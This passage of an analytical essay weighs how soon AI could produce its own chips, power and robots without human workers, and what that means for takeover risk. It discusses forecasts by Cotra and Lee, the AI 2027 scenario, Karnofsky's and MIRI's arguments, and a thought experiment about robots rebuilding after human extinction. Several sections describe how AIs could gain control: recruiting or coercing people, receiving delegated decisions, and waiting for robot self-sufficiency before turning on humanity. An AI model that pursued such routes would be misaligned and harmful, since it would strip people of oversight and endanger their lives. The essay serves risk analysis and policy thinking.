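Adequacy in production is also a slightly weaker condition than self-sufficiency. Machines that made a few chips while their power plants fell apart would count as adequate, but they wouldn't last. To be self-sufficient, they would have to replace everything they depended on at least as fast as it wore out.

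It will be hard to notice when a sector reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its work over to machines that could barely do it. It will be even harder for production, because a real test would mean sending home everyone in the supply chain, not just the workers in one factory like Fanuc's.

A supply chain is also only as self-sufficient as its least automated essential part. If AI production involved 1,000 essential, independent processes, and machines had a 99.9% chance of managing each one without humans, they would have only a 37% chance of managing them all ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). In a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, the moderator, Clara Collier, asked about the many obscure suppliers that nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of that work at around the same time, much as language models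 learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. If she is right, the processes are far from independent, and the chance of managing them all is much higher.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's forecast would imply at least 7% a year, while Lee's would imply at most about 0.5% a year for the first two decades.

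Lee and Cotra disagree less about AI itself. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. In that case, companies would spend most of his estimated 50 years developing durable robots, manufacturing them and deploying them wherever they were needed. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, and large increases in AI's general intelligence to speed up both.

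Lee's probability estimate for the next 20 years looks too low, given how quickly OpenAI's models have improved at controlling robot arms and how fast factories could expand if demand jumped. But Cotra's ten years seems too short, because self-sufficiency requires machines to do every essential job, including the rarest, and rare cases held up Waymo for years. Rare jobs would delay self-sufficiency much less if an AI could learn an unfamiliar repair in a few attempts, as a good mechanic can.

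### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

Cotra considers self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. She asked Lee about an AI population that relied on 1,000 unskilled people with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears, alongside millions of robots. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society through people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than 1,000, and later said the number might be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

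Lee's main reason is that the remaining work is scattered, so the number of people needed depends more on the number of sites than on the amount of work. Keeping one person on site at all hours takes about 4.2 full-time workers, so 5,000 mines, factories and power stations would need 21,000 people, while a million sites would need 4.2 million.

An AI could reduce the number of sites. Lee's estimate is based on a modern civilisation, which makes many products that computers and robots don't need. An AI could also accept worse chips if they came from a shorter supply chain. However, its human workers would need food, housing and doctors, so the total population would have to be larger than the number working on the machines.

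Lee also doubts that an AI would depend on just 1,000 people for long. If it needed so few, it could replace them with low-quality humanoid robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing them. If that is right, the stage that worries Cotra most, when a small group of helpers would be enough, might soon give way to full self-sufficiency.

### What AI 2027 assumes about robots

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2025, is the best-known detailed story of an AI takeover. Its co-author Eli Lifland summarises the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). AI systems automate AI research in 2027 and become far more capable than people at all cognitive work within about a year. Robots and factories multiply from 2028. By 2030 the AIs effectively run everything, although people may still formally approve decisions. In the ending the authors considered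 more likely, the AIs then kill almost everyone.

The AIs in this ending gain influence before they have many robots. Their developer lets them make strategic decisions because they decide better than its staff, and officials adopt them for the same reason. Later, the robots arrive because both the AIs and the people want them. Lifland says the AIs are in no hurry and wait until they are extremely confident they can survive on their own.

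Even the robot build-up starts with human labour. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects the outside world to look much as it does now when AI first becomes superintelligent. An AI company would then pay millions of people to build and work in its factories, and the AI would coach unskilled workers through their phones. The interviewer suggested that regulation and slow adoption would get in the way. Kokotajlo replied that they would slow things down enormously, which was why the transformation took a whole year in the scenario.

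If it took 15 years instead, the AIs would have to wait much longer before they could do without people, but they could still gain control through the decisions people had handed to them. But slower robots would weaken one of the pressures to hand over those decisions. In the scenario, a country that refuses to put AIs in charge of its industry falls hopelessly behind one that does. If factories grew only a little faster under AI management, a cautious government could wait without falling far behind.

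The scenario's other ending, in which the leading company slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to be aligned with human goals, also includes a rapid industrial build-up. Since both endings include the build-up, the robots don't determine whether the outcome is good.

The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates several times, mostly because of evidence about software. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2027 to 2028 while he was writing, and later to 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

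The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the five years of progress from 2025 to 2030 would take nearly seven. But the comparison covers measures such as programming speed and computing power, and gives almost no evidence about whether robots will arrive on schedule. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

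Lifland also now expects several companies to stay close together, whereas the scenario has one clear leader. That could leave more centres of power able to check each other, unless the government came to rely on a single company's AI.

### Working through people

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AIs could overpower humanity even if they had no bodies and were no more intelligent than people. He reasoned that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to pay for more.

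Karnofsky compares AIs attempting a takeover to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. They couldn't do physical work here themselves, but they could get people to do it by hiring them or by using promises or threats. He expects such AIs to acquire robots and factories eventually, but doesn't think they would need any to begin with.

The comparison makes a good case that a takeover wouldn't require AIs to do physical work at first, but it assumes that the AIs would want to take over and would work together. If many of the several hundred million copies sided with people, human control of the power stations would matter a great deal. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies wouldn't help if AIs everywhere had more in common with each other than with people.

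*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI wouldn't even have to recruit helpers, because people will willingly put it in charge of important systems. In its example, two investment firms have equally good AIs. One has a team check every recommended trade, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs are reliably better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can trade much more often.

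Taking control back would then mean giving up large benefits. If a hospital that uses AI saves 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI would let 100 more people die each week. The essay also describes how the US government considered a two-minute electricity shutoff to mark Thomas Edison's death in 1931. People objected to the cost and danger, so the government settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights.

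Governments sometimes withdraw machines from use, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. But that caused the public little inconvenience, because other drivers and other roads were available. MIRI's argument is stronger for a power grid that nobody remembers how to run by hand. The argument gives reason to expect that people will come to depend on AI, but whether the AI would misuse its position is a separate question.

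An AI takeover would depend more on robots if people resisted it. An AI that relied on staff to run a power station would lose control of it if they walked out, unless other workers or machines could replace them. Companies might already have installed those machines for ordinary commercial reasons. RAND warns policymakers that a single software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. But the robots wouldn't be useful for long if people still had to maintain them, as soldiers do with Ukraine's ground robots.

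### Lee's case against takeover by intelligence alone

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee reviews Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence and that nobody knows how to guarantee its goals. He thinks the weakest step in their argument is the claim that greater intelligence would give an AI enough power over the physical world to kill everyone.

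Intelligence is less decisive in the real world than in chess, where both players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board. An AI that wanted to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Lee points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War but never gained much political power. Their discoveries were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept messages, and the politicians who controlled those resources stayed in charge.

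People could also ask other AIs for help. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly ahead of its rivals, so it would have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI.

This is a strong case against a sudden takeover by an isolated AI, but a weaker one against the route in AI 2027, in which a company and a government hand the AI their resources. Fermi and Turing also didn't want to rule. Stalin did, and he rose from an administrative post in a party that already controlled a state. He didn't have to build an army or a railway, because other people ran them. But he needed years of alliances and betrayals, which supports Lee's view that gaining power is slower than winning at chess.

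Lee's point about rival AIs depends on whether they would side with people. Lifland is very unsure how similar the goals of different companies' AIs would be. If one company failed to make its AI trustworthy because the problem was hard, its competitors might well have failed too.

### Rebuilding from a few machines

Some people think an AI could survive with very few machines. In one thought experiment, everyone dies at once and leaves behind a single AI as capable as a brilliant engineer. It runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. It could use them to search houses for more chips and panels, and each set would let it run another copy of itself. The robots could also repair each other and build more robots from salvaged parts.

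An AI could get electricity from solar panels that don't depend on the grid, which can last 30 years. It would need them because power stations require constant attention, and without it the grid would fail within days or weeks. Chips may also last for decades if the AI maintains them well, so it would have a long time to work out how to make new ones. It could use a simpler method that draws circuits with a beam of electrons. This is far too slow for today's industry, but an AI that had time to wait could compensate by building enormous numbers of the machines.

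But one chip may be too few. Suppose each copy of the AI needs eight one-kilowatt chips. A 400-watt household solar panel averages perhaps 60 watts over day and night, so one copy would need about 130 panels, plus batteries. Robots would have to take the panels off roofs in all weathers, at houses they had never seen, with no one to help if they fell. Few environments are less structured, and today's robots would almost certainly fail.

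The number of robots at the start matters less than whether they can replace themselves. Suppose each robot either builds two successors before it wears out, with a probability of 60%, or builds none. $R$ is then 1.2, and the chance that a group of $n$ robots eventually dies out is

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^n$$

Two robots would die out 44% of the time, but 20 would die out only about once in 3,000 times. If $R$ were 0.5, even a million robots that each lasted a year would dwindle to about one after 20 years. The AI could use that time to find ways to raise $R$ above 1, but it would have hardly any time if it started with two robots.

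The dispute is therefore more about whether robots can repair and build each other in places that nobody maintains than about the power grid. An AI that wanted to survive would have good reason not to rely on robots being able to do this while people were still keeping everything running.

### Nanotechnology as a separate premise

Cotra thinks an AI might be able to replace people without most of the robots, factories and mines assumed so far. A superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to rule this out with much confidence, and says she and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI could discover radically new technology.

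Living things show that self-copying machines are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe trees as factories that turn air into wood. Their best guess is that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Kokotajlo notes that grass can double in a few weeks with little more than sunlight and water, and he takes this as evidence of how fast a robot economy might eventually grow.

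Lee's main objection is that biology is too complex for anyone to predict by thought alone, so an AI would need real experiments, which are slow and often fail. He finds support in the book itself, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't predict what an AI will want because it is grown through training rather than designed, and that even a very clever observer couldn't have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Lee thinks living things would surprise a superintelligent AI for the same reason.

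The time such research would take depends mainly on how many rounds of experiments must be done one after another. If each round took a week, 200 rounds would take almost four years and 20 rounds would take less than five months, however fast the AI could think. Better theories and many parallel experiments would reduce the number of rounds, but nobody knows by how much. Trees also don't make computer chips, so an AI would need either a biological substitute for chips or organisms that could help make them.

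Robots' failures in kitchens and on building sites provide almost no evidence about the nanotechnology route, which would require extraordinary biological engineering instead of dexterous robots. Forecasters should therefore estimate its probability separately. If robots had a 30% chance of making AI self-sufficient by some date, and nanotechnology had an independent 10% chance, the combined chance would be 37%. If nanotechnology's chance were 60%, the combined chance would be 72%, and evidence about robots would hardly affect the conclusion.

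### Whether needing people would protect them

An AI that depends on human labour has a reason to keep people alive. If it planned ahead, it would avoid a disaster that killed the engineers at its power plants. Those engineers could also threaten to stop work. While the AI still needed human labour, people would have time to discover that something was wrong.

But the AI wouldn't need everyone. If 20 million workers were enough, it would need about one in 175 of the world's workers. The others would be protected only as far as those 20 million depended on them or insisted on their safety. The AI could also need people's work without needing their consent, as the history of forced labour shows.

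Workers also have power only if they can act together. An engineer who alone refused to do a repair would lose their job, and an AI that could coach a beginner through the repair would soon find a replacement. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that AI's influence over culture could make it harder for people to coordinate, and that the leverage people have now will eventually pass to the AIs. Competition would speed up this shift even if no AI was plotting anything, because companies save money by replacing workers with machines.

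Dependence on people is therefore much better protection against extinction than against loss of control. It would also do little to deter an AI that didn't care about its own survival. How much a delay in robotics helps depends on who is in charge during it. Ten more years without capable robots would give people time to make AI trustworthy or agree on limits, provided they were still in charge. If they had already handed over the important decisions, the AI could use that time to automate the remaining jobs with people's enthusiastic help.

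Cotra would like someone to map all the work that goes into producing AI and track how many people it still needs. The map would be more useful if it also showed how hard each group of workers would be to replace. A thousand people who can repair chipmaking machines might have more power to stop an AI than a million who pack boxes.
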